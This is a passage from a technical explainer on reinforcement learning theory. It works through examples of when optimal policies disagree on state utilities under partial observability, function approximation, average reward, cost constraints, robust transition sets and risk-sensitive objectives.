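They also prove a limit on how much randomness is needed. Call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. With k ambiguous observations and n actions, some best memoryless policy has at most k(n − 1) positive action probabilities beyond the one that each observation requires. The maze has ten observations, two of them ambiguous, and four actions, so at most 16 of the 40 probabilities have to be positive. If no observation is ambiguous, the limit is zero and a deterministic policy is enough.

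Keeping track of time can help an agent more than randomising its actions. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe an endless row of cells with only two different appearances. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the first cell. An agent that counts its steps can always choose correctly, for a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9. The best deterministic memoryless policy repeatedly chooses correctly in two cells and then wrongly in the third, for a return of about 4.02. In their simulations, randomising brought almost no improvement. They also prove that if the policy may change with time, then for a given starting distribution the best deterministic policy is as good as the best randomised one.

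Finding a good memoryless policy is hard because the effect of changing a choice in one place can depend on the choices made elsewhere. Suppose an agent chooses a or b twice and can't remember its first choice at the second step. Choosing a twice gives a reward of 1, choosing b twice gives 2, and anything else gives 0. An agent that plans to choose a twice can't gain by changing only one of the choices, although choosing b twice would be better.

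Howard's method improves the actions in all states at once, which is safe only if the agent sees the state. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) adapt it to problems with a deadline by changing the policy one time step at a time. After each change, their method recalculates either the utilities or the probabilities of the hidden states, depending on which step it will change next. The expected total never falls, but the method may stop at a policy that, like choosing *a* twice, cannot be improved by changing a single step.

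In one small test with 16,777,216 deterministic policies, the method found the best one after 11 improvements. In a test with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, it reached a local optimum in 0.7 seconds. A policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps, took 516 seconds to reach the same result. A problem of this size has too many policies to search exhaustively for a better one, and finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Memoryless policies can still be good enough in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a benchmark in which these policies came within 20% of the best possible value in 60% of the problems.

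### Treating beliefs as states

The usual fix is for the agent to track how likely each hidden state is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) calls this probability distribution the agent's *belief state* and illustrates it with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the agent stays put if a wall blocks it.

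The agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability, moves east and doesn't see the goal. The weights are now (0.1 + 0.1)/3 for cell 1 and 0.9/3 each for cells 2 and 4. Dividing by their total of 2/3 gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future. The next belief therefore depends only on the current belief, the action and what the agent then observes, so beliefs are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. There may be infinitely many beliefs, but with finitely many actions and observations, the agent can reach only countably many from a given starting belief. If rewards are also bounded and γ is below 1, at least one policy is best from every reachable belief.

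Let b be the probability that the state is L rather than R. Going right is worth b and going left is worth 1 − b, so the true utility of the belief is the larger of the two, and the actions tie at b = 1/2. A policy can now go right at b = 0.8 and left at b = 0.3, because these are different states of the new problem.

All policies that are best from every belief give each belief the same utility. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) defines a solution by this standard, requiring it to attain the highest value at every belief reachable from the start. But such policies can still give the same hidden state different utilities. At b = 1/2, going left and going right both have an expected reward of 1/2, but if the state is L, one has an expected reward of 0 and the other 1.

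The utility of a belief also differs from the average of the utilities the agent would have if it could see the state. At b = 1/2 that average is 1, which exceeds the utility of the belief by 1/2, the value of knowing the state. If the agent could spend one step looking at the state, with no reward for that step and γ = 0.9, looking would be worth 0.9 at every belief and would be the best action whenever b is between 0.1 and 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the theory needs no special category for actions that gather information, because the problem already includes the effect of actions on beliefs.

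An agent can sometimes infer its state from the action it just took, without observing the state. In the example from Singh and colleagues, each action leaves the agent in the state where the other action is good. An agent that starts with equal odds of being in either state expects a reward of 0 on the first step and knows its state from then on, so the value of its initial belief is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

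To update a belief correctly, the agent needs an accurate model of the problem. According to Sinha and Mahajan, a simpler summary of the past is enough if it predicts the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. Dynamic programming on the summaries then works as usual. A summary without these properties can tie choices together again.

Some language-model agents replace their history with a written summary when they work on long tasks. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models the agent's belief as conditional on the summary instead of the history. If the summary leaves out a detail that determines the right action, the agent has to treat different situations alike, as it does with L and R.

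### Policies that share parameters

Choices in different states can be tied together even when the agent sees the state perfectly. In a large problem, a table with separate action probabilities for every state would be too big, so a formula or neural network with far fewer parameters replaces it. Changing one parameter then usually changes the action probabilities in many states.

Suppose the agent sees the number x = 1 in L and x = 2 in R, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is the only adjustable parameter. The agent probably goes right in both states if θ is positive, and left in both if θ is negative. It can tell the states apart, but no value of θ makes it favor right in one and left in the other.

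A second parameter almost solves the problem. Let the probability be 1/(1 + e^(−(θx + c))). With θ = −20 and c = 30, the agent goes right in L and left in R with probability 0.99995 each. Larger parameters bring both utilities closer to 1, but never to 1. No policy in this class is therefore best from both states, but for every ε above 0, some policy is ε-optimal from both. The agreement still holds approximately, as it does with infinitely many actions.

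A larger class of policies isn't always easier to learn with. Montúfar and colleagues trained five classes on their maze, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 dimensions. The smallest used the same action probabilities for every observation and did very badly. The three largest could all represent a nearly optimal memoryless policy, and of these the 23-dimensional class did best.

If the utility estimates are restricted instead of the policy, a greedy policy for those approximate utilities can lose as much as the error bound allows. Baxter and Bartlett's *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (written in 2000, posted again in 2025) therefore treats average reward as a function of the policy's parameters and adjusts those parameters directly to increase it, which generally leads to a local maximum.

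### Does discounting still define a best policy?

Reinforcement learning researchers call the use of such formulas and networks *function approximation*. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is incompatible with discounting in tasks that never end. The usual definition of an optimal policy compares utilities state by state, so it doesn't rank two policies if each is better in some states. This isn't a problem with a full table, because some policy is at least as good as all others in every state. A restricted class usually has no such policy, so "the best representable policy" is undefined until someone chooses how much weight to give each state.

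Given a weight μ(s) for each state, one can rank all policies by Σ μ(s) U^π(s) and choose one that maximises it. Naik and colleagues object to using the starting distribution as the weights, because an agent that runs forever may never return to the states where it started. They regard any other fixed weights as extra information that changes the task.

The remaining option is to weight each state by the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. With these weights, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. If the starting state is drawn from this long-run distribution, the state at every later step has the same distribution. The expected reward on each step is therefore the average reward g, and the expected discounted total is g/(1 − γ). Singh and colleagues had already proved this for partially observed problems. Naik and colleagues conclude that one should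 maximise average reward directly.

These weights can favour a policy that is worse from every state. Take the original two-state problem, where collecting pays 3, at γ = 0.4:

| Policy | Utility from A | Utility from B | Time spent in A | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work/collect | 1.67 | 3.67 | all | 1.67 |
| invest/collect | 1.43 | 3.57 | half | 2.50 |

Invest/collect does better because it spends half its time in B, the more valuable state. An algorithm that compares discounted scores in each state would choose to work instead. Naik and colleagues warn about the same discrepancy, using an example in which the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. An algorithm that acts greedily on discounted utilities takes the 1 if γ is small.

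They are right that comparing policies state by state may not identify a best one, as L and R show. But their title overstates this, since any fixed weights on the states give a well-defined discounted objective. Belomestny and colleagues, for example, define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, but also write the agent's objective as its expected utility from a random starting state. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise assigns one discounted number to each policy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such weights are appropriate for a task that never ends.

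A small change in the weights can change which policy is best. If the agent starts in L with probability 0.51, it should always go right, and the utilities of L and R are 1 and 0. If that probability is 0.49, it should always go left, and the utilities are 0 and 1. The expected utility is 0.51 in both cases. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites this kind of sensitivity to the starting distribution as a reason to avoid discounting in tasks that never end. In a fully observed problem with a table entry for every state, one policy is best for all starting distributions.

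Naik and colleagues also say an explicit objective guarantees that an optimal representable policy exists, but this isn't true of every infinite policy class. With equal weights on L and R, the objective approaches 1 in the two-parameter class above but never reaches it, so no policy in that class is optimal.

Optimal policies can also differ in the utility of hidden states when the criterion is average reward. Suppose the L and R problem repeats forever, with a fair coin deciding the next state after each action. Every policy then earns 1/2 per step on average, so all of them are optimal. But at γ = 0.9 the utility from L is p + 4.5, which ranges from 4.5 to 5.5 across policies. The bias from L is p − 1/2, so it also depends on the policy.

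*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) nevertheless adopts the proposal, citing the argument and optimising average reward, which it estimates with a running average. It calls the resulting policy optimal but notes that the policy is, strictly, only the best one the agent can represent.

Learning utilities is harder to analyse with average reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that the Bellman operator for evaluating a policy is then not a contraction in any norm, so applying it to two guesses is not guaranteed to bring them closer by any standard measure of distance. Without discounting, adding a constant to every entry of a guess adds the same constant to its update, so the gap between the original and shifted guesses doesn't shrink. The paper deals with this by adding a steady-state condition that the correct values must satisfy.

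## Cost limits, worst-case models and attitudes to risk

An objective can also make the best choice in one state depend on the choices in others, even if the agent sees every state and may use any policy. This happens when the agent has a limited budget, when it prepares for the worst case, or when it cares about more than its average total reward.

### A limit on expected cost

The operator of a data network wants to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping delays short. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) studies such problems, in which a single controller minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. Belomestny and colleagues write such a problem as maximising expected utility from a given distribution of starting states, subject to limits on other expected totals, each of which can have its own rewards and discount factor.

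Here is a small example without discounting. In state M, the action "risky" has reward 1 and cost 1, the action "safe" has reward 0 and cost 0, and both end the problem. State S leads to M with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the problem. The expected cost from the starting state may not exceed 1/2. Let q be the probability that the agent chooses "risky" in M.

| Start | Expected cost | Best q | Utility from the start | Utility from M at this q |
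|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | q/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| M | q | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two optimal policies give M utilities of 1 and 1/2, although an agent that starts in S often reaches M. Without the cost limit, a memoryless policy that is optimal from S would have to attain the true utility of M. With the limit, such a policy earns more in M than the limit allows an agent that starts in M to earn. The Bellman equation also fails, because it would use M's true utility of 1/2 to give S a utility of 1/4, but the correct utility of S is 1/2.

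An agent that remembers where it started can always take the risk if it started in S and take it half the time if it started in M. This policy is optimal from both states, and by the two-line argument, any other policy that is optimal from both has the same utilities. But even with memory, optimal policies can disagree if a fair coin picks the starting state and the limit applies to the average cost over both starts. The agent can then take the risk only when it starts in M, for utilities of 1 from M and 0 from S, or use the previous policy, for utilities of 1/2 from each. Both policies have an average cost of 1/2 and an average utility of 1/2, which is the highest utility the limit allows. In an ordinary discounted problem, by contrast, policies that are optimal for a starting distribution covering every state must have the same utility from each state.

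The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example in which the chance of a lucky start lets an agent take more risk from an unlucky one. If the agent starts on the left, it can move right, earning 1 by the main measure but losing 1 by a second measure. If it starts on the right, it earns 1 by both. Later rewards don't count, and the second measure must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move with probability 2/3. If it starts there with probability 0.75, it should move with probability 1/3, and if it always starts there, it should never move.

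### Why the agent has to randomise

A deterministic agent that starts in M has to choose "safe" and earns nothing, while one that randomises earns 1/2. Without a cost limit, randomising never raises the highest achievable utility. Even with cost limits, little randomness is needed. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with k limits, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most k more actions than a deterministic one, and the example, with one limit, needs one extra action.

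Banning randomness also makes the problem much harder to solve. With randomness, the expected costs are linear in the occupancy counts, so each limit adds one constraint to a linear program. Without randomness, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The blog post proves this with a map of N towns on which the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town. The agent can earn exactly the total for coming home every N steps only if it tours every town once, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

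Sometimes the randomness of the state can replace the coin. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider problems in which no single state has positive probability. They prove that if the starting distribution is fixed, then for any policy there is a deterministic memoryless policy with the same expected totals. For example, suppose M is a range of states numbered from 0 to 1, and the agent starts at a random point in the range. It can take the risk only when the state's number is below 1/2, or only when it is above 1/2. Both policies are optimal for this start, but almost every state's utility differs between them.

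A policy made for one starting distribution can do badly under another. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) bounds how much the best achievable value changes with the distribution, and uses these bounds to limit the loss from keeping an old policy. In the example with S and M, the best value is 1/2 for every mix of the two starts, but the best memoryless policy depends on the mix. An agent that planned for S but starts in M incurs twice the cost limit, while one that planned for M but starts in S earns 1/4 instead of 1/2.

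### How the limit changes along the way

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through his average-reward example. From state x, the agent has a 1/2 chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in "bad" states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where it makes its only choice. Action a leads to a reward of 10 per step, while action b leads to 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

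An agent that starts in y should choose b, because 10% is within the limit. For an agent that starts in x, choosing b would give an average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so it has to choose a. Once it is in y, it can no longer enter the first region, but the time it might have spent there still counts toward the average.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit. Take the original limit, subtract the expected cost in runs that don't reach y, and divide by the probability of reaching y:

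(12.5% − 1/2 × 20%) / (1/2) = 5%.

If the limit is tightened to 5% for an agent coming from x, action a is optimal from y too. They prove that such an adjustment works in general if the policy satisfies a Bellman equation that includes prices for the costs. In the example with S and M, the same calculation loosens the limit for an agent coming from S. The limit in M becomes (1/2 − 0)/(1/2) = 1, so the agent can always take the risk.

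The adjusted limit can be absurdly high. In another of their examples, the agent has a 1% chance of winning a lottery, and the expected share of time it spends broke must not exceed 30%. If it doesn't win and lives modestly, it is broke 20% of the time. The adjusted limit for a winner is then (30% − 0.99 × 20%)/0.01 = 1,020%. Since the agent can't be broke more than 100% of the time, a winner may squander everything, because winning was unlikely.

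### Ways to restore agreement under a limit

We can add the agent's remaining allowance to the state, where the allowance d is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. In (M, d) the agent takes the risk with probability min(d, 1), so the utility is also min(d, 1). In (S, d) it divides its allowance between the two possible outcomes so that the average is d. The run that ends immediately needs no allowance, so the agent can give 2d to M. If it starts with d = 1/2, it reaches M with an allowance of 1. The utility of (M, 1) is 1, and the utility of (S, 1/2) is half that, or 1/2. The Bellman equation holds again, and policies that are optimal from every state-allowance pair agree on the utility of every pair.

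Haviv remedies this by requiring the limit to hold in every run, not just on average. A policy then meets the limit from the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach. This can be very restrictive. In the example with S and M, a limit of 1/2 on every run rules out "risky" altogether. In Haviv's example, no policy meets the limit, because half the runs enter the region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. If the 12.5% limit applies only to the two regions that the agent chooses between in y, then b is best whether the agent starts in x or in y.

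Another approach is to require a policy to respect the expected cost limit from every state, not just the starting state. In the example with S and M, the agent may then take the risk at most half the time, and the best utilities are 1/4 from S and 1/2 from M. But this requirement doesn't always ensure that one memoryless policy is best from every state. Suppose S itself costs 1/4 and leads to one of two copies of M, with probability 1/2 each. To meet the limit from S, the probabilities of taking the risk in the two copies may then add up to at most 1/2. The best memoryless policy from either copy takes the risk there with probability 1/2 and never in the other copy, so no memoryless policy is best from both. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, breaks a problem with this type of requirement into smaller constrained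 problems, each of which has a uniformly optimal policy within its own policy class.

Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per unit of cost also gives an ordinary Markov decision process. The penalty is subtracted from the old reward, and all policies that are optimal from every state have the same expected total of the new reward. But a penalty can't enforce the limit. From M, the agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 1 and never takes it if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, every q is optimal, including those that break the limit and q = 0, which earns nothing. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but most lose if the other player adapts.

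### The worst case over uncertain transitions

In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set. A policy's worst-case utility is the lowest utility it has under any transition probabilities in that set, as if an opponent chose them after seeing the policy.

Grand-Clément gives an example in which only the first reward counts. It has two possible starting states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2. The expected rewards depend linearly on an unknown number p, which is between 0 and 1 and is the same for both states. The worst case is therefore always at p = 0 or p = 1.

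| State and action | Expected reward | If p = 0 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 | 1 − p | 1 | 0 |
| s0, a2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| s1, a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, a2 | 2p − 1 | −1 | 1 |

From s0, the agent should choose a1, which earns at least 0. From s1, it should also choose a1, because a2 could earn −1. The same policy is therefore best from both states, and its worst-case utility is 0 from each.

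It is not the best policy if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Let y be the probability of choosing a1 in s1. If the agent always chooses a1 in s0, its expected reward is y/2 at p = 0 and (1 − y)/2 at p = 1. The lower of these is largest at y = 1/2, where both are 1/4. At y = 1, the worst case is 0. Every policy that is optimal from s1 has y = 1, and every policy that is optimal from the even mix has y = 1/2, so no policy is optimal for both. Memory doesn't help, since only the first action matters.

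The coin flip in s1 insures the agent against doing badly in s0. The agent does badly in s0 when p = 1, and in that case action a2 does well in s1. An agent that is sure to start in s1 has no loss in s0 to offset, and flipping the coin lowers its worst-case utility from 0 to −1/2.

In an ordinary problem, a policy that is best from each state is also best for every random start, because its utility for a random start is the average of its utilities from the possible starting states. Worst-case utilities don't average this way, because the opponent can choose p = 1 against an agent in s0 and p = 0 against an agent in s1, but must choose a single p against an agent that might start in either.

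In a robust problem, the utility of a state can be ambiguous even under one fixed policy. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with γ = 1/2, many different transition probabilities give a policy its worst-case utility of 1/2 from the start. Depending on which of them is used, a state that the policy never visits can have any utility from −1/2 to 1/2. The opponent's choice in that state, like work/wait's plan for B, doesn't affect the utility from the start.

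### Uncertainty that is independent across states

Now suppose s0 and s1 have separate unknown numbers, p and p′. The opponent can choose p = 1 and p′ = 0 at the same time, so the coin flip no longer protects the agent. The agent should choose a1 in both states, whatever the starting distribution.

Grand-Clément calls a set of transition probabilities *s-rectangular* if the possibilities for each state are independent of those for the others. The name refers to the way a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Suppose the set is compact and convex, and the problem has at least two states and two actions. He proves that a policy that is best for all starting distributions then exists for every reward function and every discount factor exactly when the set is s-rectangular. The theorem allows rewards to depend on the next state, as they do in the example.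 If rewards cannot depend on the next state, some sets that are not s-rectangular keep part of the good behaviour.

Independence is sufficient because it lets the opponent choose separately in each state, as the agent does. The Bellman operator now gives each state the highest score that the agent can guarantee against all the transition probabilities allowed there. It is still a monotone contraction, so it has a single fixed point. The agent's best choices in each state combine into one policy. The opponent's choices combine into one set of transition probabilities, which is allowed because of independence. Against these probabilities, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which no policy, even one with memory, scores higher from any state than the fixed point's value for that state. The agent's policy guarantees that value from every state, so it is best for every starting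 distribution.

The proof that independence is necessary works by contradiction. If the states are linked, some rewards make the opponent's best choice in some state depend on whether the agent is sure to start there or could start anywhere. Grand-Clément adjusts these rewards so that any policy that is best for all starting distributions must use every action in that state. Such a policy must be a best reply to both of the opponent's choices, so all actions must score equally under each of them. But the two choices require the action probabilities to have different proportions, so no policy can satisfy both.

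Convexity matters too, because without it an agent with memory can do better than one without. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, returning to them after each visit. One door always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In Grand-Clément's version, the reward comes one step after the choice, so with γ = 0.9 an agent that flips a coin every time has a worst-case utility of about 2.37. An agent with memory can flip a coin once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on, which raises this to about 4.29. The uncertainty concerns only one state, so it is trivially independent, but the set contains just two possibilities and is not convex. If the set also includes every mixture of the two, the opponent can make both doors lead to the reward half the time. The agent then learns nothing by trying them, and can guarantee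 at most about 2.37 even with memory.

Assuming independence can be too pessimistic, because it can allow misfortunes that can't happen together. In the example with s0 and s1, this lowers the best guarantee for the even mix from 1/4 to 0. Sometimes we can instead keep the link between states and add information to the state. Grand-Clément describes a "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the opponent may depart from the expected transition probabilities only a limited number of times. If the agent can observe how many departures have occurred, adding that count to the state restores a policy that is best from every state.

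For example, suppose the agent has to cross a river twice, without discounting. Crossing by bridge earns 1, or 0 if the bridge fails, and crossing by ferry always earns 0.4. The bridge can fail at most once. The agent should try the bridge first. If it fails, the agent should use it again, because the second crossing is certain to earn 1. If it holds, the agent should take the ferry, because the bridge could still fail. The utility before the second crossing therefore depends on the number of failures so far, and is 1 after one failure and 0.4 after none. This policy guarantees a total of at least 1, whereas taking the ferry twice earns only 0.8.

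### Equal means and different spreads

If an agent's only options are a sure reward of 1 and an even gamble on 0 or 2, both have a utility of 1 and both are optimal, but the variance of the total reward is 0 for the sure reward and 1 for the gamble. Even Blackwell-optimal policies can differ in variance, since they need only have the same expected reward at each step.

An agent that prefers less variance can use it to break ties. Suppose it considers only policies that are best from every state. They all share the utilities U, so the variance of the total after taking action a in state s is

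Var(R + γU(s′)) + γ² × (expected variance from s′),

where R is the random reward and s′ the next state. The first term doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. Minimising the variance is therefore an ordinary discounted problem, with this term as the cost and γ² as the discount factor. With finitely many states and actions, some policy has the lowest variance from every state among the best policies, and all such policies share that variance. If state S leads to the choice above without a reward and γ = 1/2, the lowest variance from S is 0, and always gambling gives 1/4.

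Algorithms that learn the whole distribution of the total reward have more trouble with ties. The Bellman update for distributions takes the action with the highest mean in the next state, multiplies that action's distribution by γ and adds the reward. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved that the update for a fixed policy is a contraction if we measure the gap between two distributions by how far probability must move on average to turn one into the other. But the update that chooses the best action is not a contraction in any metric on distributions.

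For example, two guesses might both be right about the sure reward, while one overestimates both outcomes of the gamble by 0.01 and the other underestimates them by 0.01. The guesses are then 0.02 apart, but the gamble looks better under the first and the sure reward looks better under the second. After one update with γ = 1/2, the total from S is about 0 or 1 with equal probability under the first guess, and exactly 1/2 under the second. The distance between the guesses grows from 0.02 to 0.5. The two means for S differ by only 0.005, because the means follow the ordinary Bellman update.

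Bellemare and colleagues also showed that repeated updates may never settle on one distribution, even though the means converge. The textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Bellemare, Dabney and Mark Rowland, proves that the distributions do converge if there is only one optimal policy. With finitely many states and actions, the means eventually become accurate enough that the greedy policy stops changing. From then on, every update uses that one policy, and the update for a fixed policy is a contraction.

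### A target for the total

Suppose the agent maximizes its chance of a total reward of at least 2. It first receives 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and then chooses between the sure reward of 1 and the gamble.

| Second choice | Chance of success after 0 | Chance of success after 1 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sure 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always the gamble | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
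| The gamble after 0, the sure 1 after 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

The right choice depends on what the agent has already earned, unlike with the usual objective. A policy that ignores past rewards therefore can't be best in both cases.

Adding the running total to the state solves this. We replace the original rewards with a single reward at the end, which is 1 if the total is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the chance of success, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with a deadline. Its true utilities are 3/4 at the start, 1/2 after earning 0, and 1 after earning 1. All policies that are optimal from every extended state (the original state plus the running total) agree on these utilities.

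With discounting, the agent can keep track of how much reward it still needs. If it needs x and receives r, then it needs (x − r)/γ from the next step on. For example, an agent with γ = 1/2 that needs 2 and receives 1 still needs 2, because later rewards count for half as much.

### Measures of risk

Some attitudes to risk don't require the agent to remember its earnings. The *entropic risk measure*, one of several that Grand-Clément defines, scores a random total X as

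−(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)],

where a larger λ means more caution. At λ = 1, the gamble on 0 or 2 scores about 0.57. If the agent has already earned c, the factor e^(−λc) comes out of the expectation and adds c to every option's score, so the ranking stays the same.

With discounting, however, the agent needs to know the time. Discounting shrinks a gamble t steps away by the factor γ^t, so the agent treats it as if λ were smaller by that factor. Suppose the choice is between the gamble and a sure 0.8, with λ = 1 and γ = 1/2. If the agent chooses immediately, it prefers the sure reward. If it chooses two steps from now, the effective λ is 1/4, so the gamble scores about 0.88 and the agent prefers it. Including the time in the state lets one policy make both choices.

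Another common measure, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average over the worst fraction λ of outcomes. For λ = 1/2, the sure reward scores 1 and the gamble scores 0. Grand-Clément states a theorem that links such measures to worst-case models. The conditional value at risk is the lowest mean an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities, multiplying each by at most 1/λ. With λ = 1/2, the opponent can double the gamble's probability of giving 0 from 1/2 to 1.

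At every step, an agent can apply this measure to the reward plus the discounted utility of the next state. The opponent then changes the probabilities separately for each state and action. The uncertainty is therefore independent across states, and a single policy is again best from every state.

Applying the measure to the final total can give a different result from applying it at each step. Suppose the agent takes the gamble twice, without discounting. Measured step by step with λ = 1/2, each gamble scores 0, so the two together score 0, as if the agent were certain to lose both. The total is actually 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average of its worst half is 1.

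An agent that cares about the final total has to keep track of its earnings, as it does with a target. The conditional value at risk of a total X is the highest value, over all numbers b, of

b − (1/λ) × (expected amount by which X falls short of b).

For the two gambles, this maximum is reached at b = 2, where the value is 2 − 2 × (1/4 × 2) = 1. For a fixed b, minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary problem once the state includes the agent's total earnings so far. But the best b can depend on where the agent starts, so two agents that reach the same state with the same earnings may still be right to act differently.
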